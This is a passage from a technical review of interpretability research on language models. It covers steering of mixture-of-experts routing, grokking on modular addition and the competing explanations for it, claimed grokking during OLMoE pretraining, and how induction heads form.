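The bias changes the router's scores but not the hidden state, so the experts at the first steered layer receive the same input as they would without it. Any change in that layer's output must come from which experts ran and how much weight they had. From the second steered layer onwards, the hidden state also includes the effects of earlier steering, so the routers may select different experts for that reason too.

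Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much the effect of replacing an expert depends on later layers then choosing different experts. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B. On the last token of multiple-choice questions, they replaced one selected expert at each of up to three layers and recorded the change in the gap between two answers' logits. When they made later layers keep their original experts, the average change was 91 per cent as large in the Qwen model and 93 per cent in Gemma4, so most of the average effect doesn't depend on later layers switching experts. However, the switches make individual effects hard to predict. In the Qwen model, a gradient-based prediction was off by 0.055 logits on average when later experts could change, and by 0.0002 when they stayed fixed.

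### From Python types to digits

Athmaram and colleagues first steered the format of the output, using the colon. Ye and colleagues had found that the colon takes one path in Python type annotations, such as "total: int", and another in clock times. Athmaram and colleagues sent the colon in Python code down the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39 and let the model continue. The share of digits in the continuation rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 on the random path.

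The reported 44-fold increase is relative to the random path, which itself removed most of the digits that the model would normally write. Compared with the unsteered model, the increase is about ninefold, which is still large. The path changed the kind of characters the model wrote, but the steered text consisted of digit strings such as "188108824081" rather than recognisable times.

### From Chinese religion words to English ones

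A path built from English religion words might simply make the model repeat those words. To rule this out, they built the path from Chinese religion words and steered 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". English religion words became 7.1 times as probable as on the random path. For a second, held-out list of religion words, the ratio was 12.4. The effect was also larger than with any of 30 different random paths.

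Steering had little effect on the generated text. The probability of religion words rose from 0.0012 to 0.0083, but a model sampling at the higher rate would still start a religion word only about once in 120 tokens. A path for money made money words 3.6 times as probable as on the random path, but they made up about 1 per cent of the generated words, no more than on the random path.

### Do digits keep themselves going?

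Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats appear in the text because they reinforce themselves, since another digit becomes more likely once the model has written one. They tested this by steering only some of 12 generated tokens.

| Steered tokens | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| First only | 0.21 |
| First four | 0.60 |
| All after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |

The most informative result comes from steering only the first four tokens, which gave a digit share of 0.60. If all four had become digits and the other eight had returned to the unsteered rate, the share would have been about 0.39, assuming tokens of equal length. The model therefore kept writing digits after the steering stopped. The digits already written may not be the only reason, because the model can also attend to hidden states it computed under steering. Giving the same digits to a fresh, unsteered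 model would separate the two explanations.

The researchers hypothesise that concept words don't reinforce themselves, but they didn't run the corresponding test. The hypothesis is somewhat surprising, since a text that mentions prayer seems more likely to mention scripture. A simpler explanation is that steering initially had too weak an effect on religion words. Steering layers 16 to 31 gave clock-time tokens a probability of 0.457, while religion words stayed below 0.01. The text therefore contained few religion words that could make later ones more likely. Inserting a religion word into the prompt and counting how many more follow would test whether these words reinforce themselves.

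### The expert or its weight?

The main limit of these experiments is that the bias is large. The router normally gives its top-ranked expert a weight of about 0.42, but the bias raises the target expert's weight to about 0.96. Suppose the target expert scores 3 below seven equally scored experts. With the bias it scores 5 above them, and its weight is $e^5/(e^5+7)$, or about 0.95. The other seven share the remaining 5 per cent, so the layer is close to running one expert instead of eight.

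The extra weight affects the output even when the target expert already ranks first. With a bias of 6, the expert ranked first at every steered layer, and raising the bias to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457. In another experiment, Athmaram and colleagues put either the religion expert or a random expert among the selected experts and set its weight directly. At a weight of 0.42, the religion expert made religion words 3.45 times as probable as in the unsteered model, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.4 to 9.8. On the second word list, the interval included 1, which means no effect. At a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the ratio was 0.95.

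The model rescales the selected weights to sum to one, which raised the nominal 0.42 to 0.55 and 0.125 to 0.27. So even an expert with about twice an equal share of the weight had no detectable effect on religion words. The path changes the output mainly when its experts dominate their layers, which is less common in ordinary routing.

The effect also depends on which expert receives the weight. The random expert never raised the probability of religion words above the unsteered level, whatever its weight. An expert might also have a large effect because the model uses it often or because its output is long. Under the full bias, though, the religion path made religion words 3.7 times as probable as did a path of experts matched for frequency of use, and 6.6 times as probable as did a path matched for output length. On the second word list, the ratios were 7.4 and 1.5, so the size of the advantage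 depends on the comparison.

### Nine concepts and four models

Of the nine concepts tested, only religion and money steered strongly, with effects roughly 20 and 6 times that of the random path. Law steered weakly, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time didn't steer reliably. The ranking correlated only weakly with how distinctive or how rare a concept's words were (0.11 for each). But with nine concepts, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

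Religion may also rank high partly because its words are unusually easy to promote. The nature path multiplied the odds of religion words by about five and lowered the odds of nature words. The religion path was more effective, multiplying the odds of religion words by about 13.

The effect was weaker in the other models:

| Model | Experts selected | Concepts with their own path | Religion words, relative to random path |
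|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 |

Athmaram and colleagues conclude that steering depends on whether a concept has its own path. Their figures fit this conclusion poorly, because Qwen1.5-MoE had the fewest distinct paths but the second-strongest effect.

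OLMoE doesn't rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to one, so the bias raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98 and made the layer's output much larger. Format steering then failed, but the larger output hid an effect. Restoring the usual total raised the share of digits from 0.043 to 0.281, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. Religion words were still no more probable than in the unsteered model.

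### Experts with a single output direction

Results are clearer in much smaller models, where an expert's effect is easier to read from its weights. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained models with 76 to 84 million weights on Wikipedia text. Each layer has 1,024 experts, and each expert is a single neuron:

$$E_i(x) = g(d_i \cdot x)\, u_i$$

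The expert reads the hidden state along one direction, $d_i$, and writes along another, $u_i$. Multiplying $u_i$ by the unembedding matrix shows which words the expert promotes. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "earlier", and another promotes European capitals.

The paper calls these experts monosemantic by construction, but a single direction can promote unrelated words. By its own count, only about 15 per cent of the experts were clearly specialised in one category, and 65 per cent were moderately polysemantic.

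Their router places each token and expert in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts closest in direction to the token. Moving tokens towards a time expert raised the probability of time words by a median of 321 per cent over 44 prompts. Blocking the time expert on prompts that called for time words lowered the probability of those words by 33.7 per cent. Blocking a geography expert on prompts that called for geographical words lowered their probability by 23.2 per cent, and rewriting that expert's output direction lowered it by 45.8 per cent. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

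The control for these blocking experiments is weak. Blocking random experts had no effect, but a token uses at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a randomly chosen expert would rarely have been active anyway. A fairer control would block a random one of the experts the router had selected. The interventions still show that the output can depend on a particular expert. Steering also worked in a version with an ordinary linear router, so it doesn't depend on the 64-dimensional space.

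### Five routing designs with similar quality

If particular experts matter, the way a model chooses them might matter too. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compares five versions of the same router. The first selects 12 experts at once, and the second does the same but learns how strongly to scale their output. The third selects four experts in each of three rounds and recalculates the token's position between rounds. The fourth varies the number of rounds by layer, and the fifth uses a separate projection for each round.

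Each design was trained three times, and all 15 models reached a perplexity between 33.93 and 34.72. A statistical test confirmed that every pair of designs was equivalent to within about one point.

The result covers variants of one type of router. A standard linear router with about five times as many routing weights reached 32.76, and the 64-dimensional router reached 33.14 when given a similar number of weights. Routers with fixed random expert positions reached 35.03, and a fixed assignment with no learning reached 36.04.

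In the same study, a model with no router and only 12 ordinary neurons per layer reached a perplexity of 34.49, in the middle of the range for the five routing designs. Choosing 12 neurons from 1,024 was hardly better than always using the same 12. This makes the equivalence of the five designs less surprising, because if routing adds so little to quality, different ways of routing can hardly differ much. Switching off all the experts raised perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5, which shows that the trained model depends on their output but not that it depends on a particular way of choosing them.

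Individual experts can matter even though different routing designs perform equally well, because the two experiments change the model at different times. Blocking an expert in a trained model removes something the other weights have adapted to, whereas a new routing design is in place from the start of training, so the experts can adapt to it.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also report that training with different random seeds produces experts with different weights but overlapping functions. They matched each expert to the most similar one in a second model and found that the words the two promoted overlapped by about 0.15, or roughly 5 of the top 20. This is closer to 5 times the random level than to the 500 times they report, because they compared the best of 1,024 matches with the average for one random pair. The best match among 1,024 random sets of words would overlap by about 0.03.

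### What carries over to large models

Removing a single expert has much less effect in a large model. Athmaram and colleagues removed one naturally selected religion expert from Qwen3-30B-A3B and compared the effect with that of removing a matched expert. The difference in the probability of religion words was −0.26 percentage points, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.04. Each token uses 384 experts across this model's layers, compared with 96 in the small models if each layer uses 12, so losing one may matter less. Removing a whole path would better test whether the model depends on it.

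Changing the whole selection at one layer has a clearer effect. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* compared the router's choice at the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 alternative sets of eight experts, using correct solutions to mathematics problems. The experts' weights were computed from the router's own scores, without an added bias. On 79 per cent of tokens the choice hardly mattered, because the correct next token had a probability of 99.6 per cent with the router's choice and 99.8 per cent with the best set. On the hardest 7 per cent of tokens, these probabilities were 40.2 and 60.6 per cent.

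The best set was picked using the right answer, so some gain would appear even if all the sets were equally good on average. The gap still shows that the choice of experts can change the prediction at realistic weights, mainly when the model is uncertain. The pattern was similar in OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Nobody has shown that the equivalence of routing designs holds in larger models. Ternovtsii and Bilak explicitly don't claim it for models with billions of weights, and their linear router's better result is a reason for caution about it even in small models.

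### Using English experts for other languages

Changing how tokens are routed can also make large models slightly better. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, found that models route translations of the same text most similarly in the middle layers. The more closely a language's routing in those layers matched English routing, the better the model understood that language. This could simply be because models have better hidden states for familiar languages, so they changed the routing directly to test whether it had an effect.

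The researchers first looked for middle-layer experts that processed many more tokens in English mathematics than in general English text. The usual threshold was a difference of 30 percentage points, so an expert active on 45 per cent of mathematics tokens and 10 per cent of general ones would qualify. They then promoted these experts when the model answered mathematics questions in other languages, and did the same for medicine. Depending on the model, they either raised the expert's score by half a standard deviation of the layer's scores or set it to the highest score. The table gives average accuracy in the other languages, in per cent.

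| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Medicine, before | Medicine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 | 78.0 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9 | 71.5 | 63.8 | 64.5 |

English accuracy in mathematics fell slightly in all three models. This suggests that the experts were underused specifically in other languages, although English had less room to improve. Results in those languages varied, with Swahili mathematics rising by 9.6 points in gpt-oss-20b and Thai falling by 4.4 in Qwen3. The researchers also tuned the layers, threshold and strength for each model. If they did this on the test questions, part of the small average gain may come from choosing the best settings. Promoting experts outside the middle layers made results worse.

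In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to Qwen3-30B-A3B. Steering six languages towards shared experts associated with English raised average accuracy in mathematics by 1.9 points, while steering towards experts associated with Chinese raised it by 0.7. They attribute the gains to similarity between languages, but German didn't improve when steered towards the English experts, and Swahili accounted for almost two-thirds of the total gain.

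They also blocked the experts that mainly served one language. Blocking them in early layers lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics in that language by 11.4 points on average, and from 54.8 to 6.8 per cent in Swahili. Blocking them in late layers often made the model switch language. The share of answers in the right language fell from 90.9 to 56.9 per cent on average, and from 88.0 to 3.6 per cent for French. Blocking them in the middle layers changed little, though these layers contain fewer such experts. This may help explain why Athmaram and colleagues, who usually steered the middle layers, could shift the model towards religion but not towards another language.

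## A small network that memorises addition and then learns the rule

Steering shows what a finished model's output depends on, but not how training produced that dependence. The effects of training are easier to study in a small network that learns a task with a known rule, because researchers can work out the whole computation and trace it back through the checkpoints. The best-studied task is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$, each smaller than a modulus $P$, and has to output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $P$. With $P = 7$, for example, the correct output for 5 and 4 is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

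In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small tasks of this kind. A network could fit all its training examples while doing no better than chance on unseen ones, then reach perfect accuracy on the unseen examples much later in training. They named this delayed improvement grokking, and found that networks with smaller training sets needed more training to reach it.

### Adding numbers as angles

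Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo $P = 113$. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The model soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the test pairs approached 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

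They then worked out how the finished network adds. The embedding matrix places each number on a circle, at the angle $wa$ with $w = 2\pi k/P$. The frequency $k$ is the number of times the numbers from 0 to $P-1$ wind round the circle. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and the attention heads and feed-forward network combine the two numbers through the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
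$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

This adds the angles, and because a full turn leads back to the same point, it also computes the remainder. The output matrices then give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest for the right answer.

When $P = 7$ and $k = 1$, each number is 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the last. For 5 + 4, the two angles are therefore 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. They add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9, the angle of 2. The table gives the score of each answer at this frequency and at $k = 2$.

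| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answer at either frequency alone. This lead grows to 1.60 when the network adds the scores from both frequencies, because different wrong answers score highest at each one. With $P = 113$, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

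The best evidence that the network works this way comes from removing or replacing parts of it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple function of a single frequency. Replacing their activations with these functions raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

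### Gradual progress behind a sudden jump

Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to define two progress measures, which they could compute at every stage of training. The restricted loss measures how well the network would do with the rule alone. To compute it, they kept only a constant and the waves in the logits that belong to the rule, which are $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies. The excluded loss measures how well the network would do on the training pairs without the rule, and they computed it by removing the key frequencies.

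| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops sharply |

During circuit formation, the network kept answering the training pairs correctly but came to rely on the rule to do so. The total size of the weights also fell, gradually at first and then steeply during cleanup. Most of the rule was therefore in place before test accuracy jumped.

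Accuracy can jump even if the weights change smoothly, because the memorised answers and the rule both contribute to the logits. Suppose that, on an unseen pair, the memorised part raises a wrong answer's logit 6 above the right one's. The network will keep choosing the wrong answer until the rule favours the right one by more than 6. If many test pairs cross this threshold at about the same time, accuracy rises abruptly. The test loss has no such threshold, so this doesn't fully explain why the loss also stayed high until cleanup. Nanda and colleagues attribute its late drop to weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step and eventually removed the memorised part.

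*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Researchers could not have computed the restricted loss during this run because they did not yet know the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the jump will happen.

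Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used measures that don't require knowing the final frequencies. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition with $P = 31$, and decided before the runs to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. In that window, every network answered all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90 per cent.

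At various points in training, they also fitted a new output layer to the hidden layer, using only the training pairs and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This new layer reached 90 per cent accuracy on the test pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The hidden features could therefore support the rule well before the network's own output layer made full use of them. But their training method takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving even when the loss hardly changes. This delay may be less clear under ordinary training.

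### Why the rule displaces the memorised answers

Once the network has memorised the training pairs, its answers to them are already correct, so it is not obvious why training should replace them with a rule. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay makes the difference. They write it as a penalty on the size of the weights $\theta$:

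$$L = L_{pred} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

They call a circuit more efficient if it produces equally large logits with smaller weights. Suppose a memorising circuit needs weights of total length 20 to give the right answers a lead of 10, while a circuit that computes the rule needs weights of total length 10 for the same lead. The penalties are $200\alpha$ and $50\alpha$. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the rule circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though the predictions on the training pairs stay the same.

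The delay arises because the network learns to memorise faster than it learns the rule. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation that combined two lookup tables, one that was right only on the training data and one that was right everywhere. The test loss fell late only when the second table was both more efficient and slower to learn. When the two tables were learned at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss, and when the second table was less efficient, the test loss never fell.

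The account also predicts that memorising is more efficient than the rule below some critical training set size and less efficient above it, because a memorising circuit has to store something more for each additional pair, while the rule already covers it. Varma and colleagues first tested the two kinds of circuit separately. As the training set grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but networks that relied almost entirely on the rule did not.

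A more surprising prediction was that grokking could run in reverse, which they call ungrokking. They trained a network on all the pairs until it had learned the rule, then continued training on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero, although the network had previously answered them correctly and no new example contradicted the rule. The subset size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. This also follows from the account, because changing $\alpha$ multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

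Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, Varma and colleagues found at least 6 that ended with partial test accuracy. The example they show had 83 per cent accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because the theory would also be consistent with one circuit taking over completely. They suspect that many of these runs would have reached full accuracy with more training.

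Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the account, because changing only which solution is more efficient makes the network go back from the rule to memorisation. The account doesn't explain why the rule is slower to learn, which the paper lists as an open problem.

### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, because grokking sometimes occurs without it. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a small network learned addition with $P = 10$ in 20 per cent of runs without weight decay and in 90 per cent with a decay of 0.1. At 1.0 no run succeeded, because the penalty was too strong for the network to learn. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), all the runs with moderate weight decay generalised within 15,000 epochs, and none without it did. But no single threshold on a measure of weight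 size early in training separated the runs that later generalised from the rest.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that networks trained without weight decay often fail to learn the rule because computers store numbers with limited precision. Once all the training answers are correct, scaling up every logit lowers the loss without changing any prediction, and the gradient soon points mainly in this direction. With the usual 32-bit numbers, once the right answer's logit exceeds all the others by about 16, the other answers' exponentials are too small to change the sum in the softmax. The loss then becomes exactly zero, the gradient for the right answer disappears, and learning stops.

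To test this, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Their networks then learned addition with $P = 113$ from 40 per cent of the pairs without weight decay, and the networks' weights grew substantially during learning. In a separate experiment, they removed the component of each gradient that points along the current weights, because that component mainly scales the logits. The networks then generalised quickly, without first overfitting.

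These results suggest that limited numerical precision, more than which solution training favours, may explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularisation, such as weight decay. They also show that grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink. But they don't rule out that training favours efficient circuits, since a network can come to produce larger logits relative to the size of its weights even while all its weights grow. Prieto and colleagues cite work showing that gradient descent does this in some networks without weight decay, as long as the arithmetic is precise enough. Varma and colleagues suggest that a similar effect could extend their account.

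### From nearly fixed to changing features

The main rival account concerns how far training changes the network's features. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, start from the fact that a network $f$ whose weights $w$ have moved only slightly from their initial values $w_0$ behaves like a linear model:

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

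In the lazy regime, the gradients $\nabla_w f(w_0, x)$ act as fixed features, and training only learns how to combine them. These random initial features may be enough to fit the training examples but unsuited to the rule. In that case, the network generalises only once it enters the rich regime, where its weights have moved far enough to change the features.

Kumar and colleagues controlled the transition by multiplying the network's output by a factor. If the factor is 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to fit the training data, so the features barely change. In a simple regression task without weight decay, larger factors lengthened the delay before generalisation, and small ones eliminated it. The weights grew while the network generalised. Adjusting the factor could also eliminate grokking in the transformer Nanda and colleagues had studied.

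The transformer result is harder to interpret. According to *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026), networks with different output factors don't undergo comparable updates when trained with adaptive optimisers such as AdamW. The factor may therefore affect more than how fast features change. The account also doesn't obviously explain why a network that had already learned good features should return to memorising on a smaller training set.

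A delay can occur without the features changing. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved the equations for linear models, whose features are fixed, and showed that they can grok too. In these models, weight decay slowly removes a component of the weights that doesn't affect the training predictions but causes errors on new data.

### What the newer results decide

Recent theory tends to combine the two accounts. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution, followed by a slow one that reduces the size of the weights and leads to the rich solution. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, propose a mechanism that links weight decay to changing features. Weight decay prevents the network from fitting its targets exactly. For a network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error,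 the fraction of a target component that remains as error after the initial fit is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay and $\Lambda$ measures how easily the current features can produce that component. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a component with $\Lambda = 1$ keeps 2 per cent of its error, while one with $\Lambda = 0.02$ keeps 50 per cent. The leftover error is therefore concentrated in whatever the features represent poorly, and it continues to strengthen the features after all the training answers are correct.

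The theory predicts that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 networks on addition with $P = 23$, and those that grokked followed this pattern, as did a smaller set of transformers. But they point out that models with fixed features have the same timing, so we can't use it to distinguish between the mechanisms.

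In a network trained with $P = 97$, the wave patterns expected of the rule kept strengthening between updates 3,000 and 20,000, and much of this strengthening came after training accuracy had stopped rising. This confirms that the features change, but not that the leftover error causes the change. The theory assumes, rather than derives, that the error strengthens the relevant features.

The evidence doesn't rule out either account, and for modular addition they partly overlap, because building an efficient circuit changes the features. The lazy regime helps explain why the network fits the training data first, and efficiency best explains which solution survives under weight decay. It is less clear why the network learns the rule without weight decay. One test would be to repeat the ungrokking experiment without weight decay, using Prieto and colleagues' replacement for the softmax to keep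 learning from stalling. If the network still went back to memorising, something other than weight decay would have to favour the more efficient solution.

### Two ways to add on a circle

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks trained on modular addition can learn different algorithms, whereas both accounts describe the rule as if a network could learn it in only one way. Some networks add angles, as Nanda and colleagues' network does, using an algorithm the paper calls the clock. Others use an algorithm it calls the pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

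With $P = 7$ and $k = 1$, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies at 231.4 degrees. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies at 51.4 degrees, on the opposite side of the same line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2. All pairs with the same sum modulo 7 have midpoints on the same line, so the line identifies the answer. However, a midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the two numbers. On a circle of radius 1, the distance is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 6 and 3, which makes the answer harder to read for the second pair. Other frequencies can compensate, because a pair's midpoint may be close to the centre at one frequency and further out at another.

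Both algorithms can reach high accuracy, so we can't tell which one a network uses from good results on unseen pairs. A progress measure designed for one may also work poorly for the other. The restricted loss keeps only waves that depend on $a+b$, so it would discard part of a pizza network's logits, which also depend on $a-b$. The efficiency of the learned rule may also vary between networks. Varma and colleagues found large differences between random seeds and suggest that networks find different circuits for the same algorithm, for example with different key frequencies.

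### Does OLMoE grok during pretraining?

Language models don't train on a few thousand examples over and over, so it is an open question whether grokking has any counterpart in their pretraining. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim to have found one in OLMoE, and they use the model's expert paths to explain it. They examined 10 checkpoints with 10,000 pretraining texts and 10,000 benchmark questions in each of mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

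They counted a text as memorised from the checkpoint where its loss became low and then stayed close to its final value. They grouped the texts by that checkpoint, grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, and paired groups with similar content. In the pairs they show, benchmark accuracy rose sharply some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

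The sharp rise comes largely from how the questions are grouped. If we collect the questions that a model answers reliably from a certain checkpoint onwards, accuracy on them will rise at that checkpoint whatever happens inside the model. Even so, benchmark scores continue to improve after the loss on some texts has settled.

Li and colleagues defined a routing path for each whole text, unlike the single-token paths described earlier. At each layer, they ranked the experts by their average routing weight over the text and kept the top ones until their combined weight reached 0.7. They compared two texts by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's list of experts into the other's. Early in pretraining, most texts had nearly the same path. The paths then diverged, and after memorisation they became more alike again, most clearly in the early layers. In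 the last layer, they continued to diverge.

More similar paths could mean that the model has begun to process related texts in the same way, as Li and colleagues suggest. But the distance also depends on the lengths of the lists. If the router concentrates its weight on fewer experts, each list needs fewer experts to reach 0.7, and shorter lists need fewer edits even if the texts share no more experts. Comparing the proportion of experts that texts share would avoid this problem.

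Path distance had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with benchmark accuracy, depending on the area. These figures exclude the checkpoints before accuracy began its steady rise, and the rank correlations Li and colleagues report suggest that they used only four to six checkpoints. Almost any two quantities that change steadily over so few checkpoints will be strongly correlated. Li and colleagues also didn't alter the routing to test whether more similar paths improve the answers.

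The more basic problem is that a low training loss does not necessarily mean OLMoE has memorised a text. The small transformer had memorised its training pairs, since it answered them correctly but failed on unseen pairs of the same kind. OLMoE sees most texts about once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on it. A low loss on such a text must come from what the model learned from other texts, so the model is already generalising.

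Research on small networks also gives reason to doubt that grokking would occur under these conditions. Nanda and colleagues found that training and test losses fell together when there was enough training data, and pretraining on a constant supply of new text is close to that situation. Varma and colleagues expect language models to contain many circuits that differ in efficiency and speed of learning, so there may be no sharp switch from one solution to another. Li and colleagues show that routing and benchmark performance keep changing after the loss on some texts has settled, but not that OLMoE first memorises and then learns a rule. To show that, they would need to find that the gap between the loss on texts the model has trained on and the loss on unseen texts from the same source opens and later closes.

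## How attention heads that copy earlier patterns form

Language models go through an abrupt change during pretraining that researchers have traced to circuits made up mainly of induction heads. These are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. Elhage and colleagues first described these heads in transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks.

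### The two-step circuit

Suppose a model is given "Marie Curie met Marie" and must predict the next token. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on the dot product of the query vector at position $i$ and the key vector at position $j$, so a head reads mostly from positions whose keys match its query.

First, a head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. This previous-token head marks every token with its predecessor:

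| Position | Token | Mark | Matches a query for "after Marie"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie | none | no |
| 2 | Curie | after "Marie" | yes |
| 3 | met | after "Curie" | no |
| 4 | Marie | after "met" | no |

At position 4, the induction head in a later layer turns the current token into a query for "after Marie". The query matches the key at position 2, so the head copies "Curie" from there, raising that token's logit. The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including tokens that never occurred together in training.

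The circuit needs two layers because "Curie" and the second "Marie" share no information at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. The key at position 2, "Curie", contains nothing about "Marie" until the first layer copies in information about the preceding token.

### An abrupt change early in pretraining

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They identified induction heads by giving the models a sequence of random tokens, repeated once, and checking which heads attended to the right earlier token and raised its logit. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions without changing its weights. They measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

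In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss briefly fell faster, which left a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

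The changes in the models' predictions of individual tokens are consistent with a circuit that copies earlier patterns. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues made them easier to form. They let each head mix the key at position $j$ with the one before it:

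$$k_j \leftarrow s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where the model learns the number $s$, between 0 and 1, for each head. The key for "Curie" can now contain "Marie" without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small attention-only models, the researchers also removed heads one at a time and found that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

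For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from their largest models, for which they had only 15 checkpoints. They acknowledge that the models might be learning to combine layers in general at this point, which would allow several mechanisms to form together. The mechanism may also change afterwards, even though the score stays steady. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving, so the models may need new mechanisms just to maintain the score.

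### Why the circuit forms suddenly

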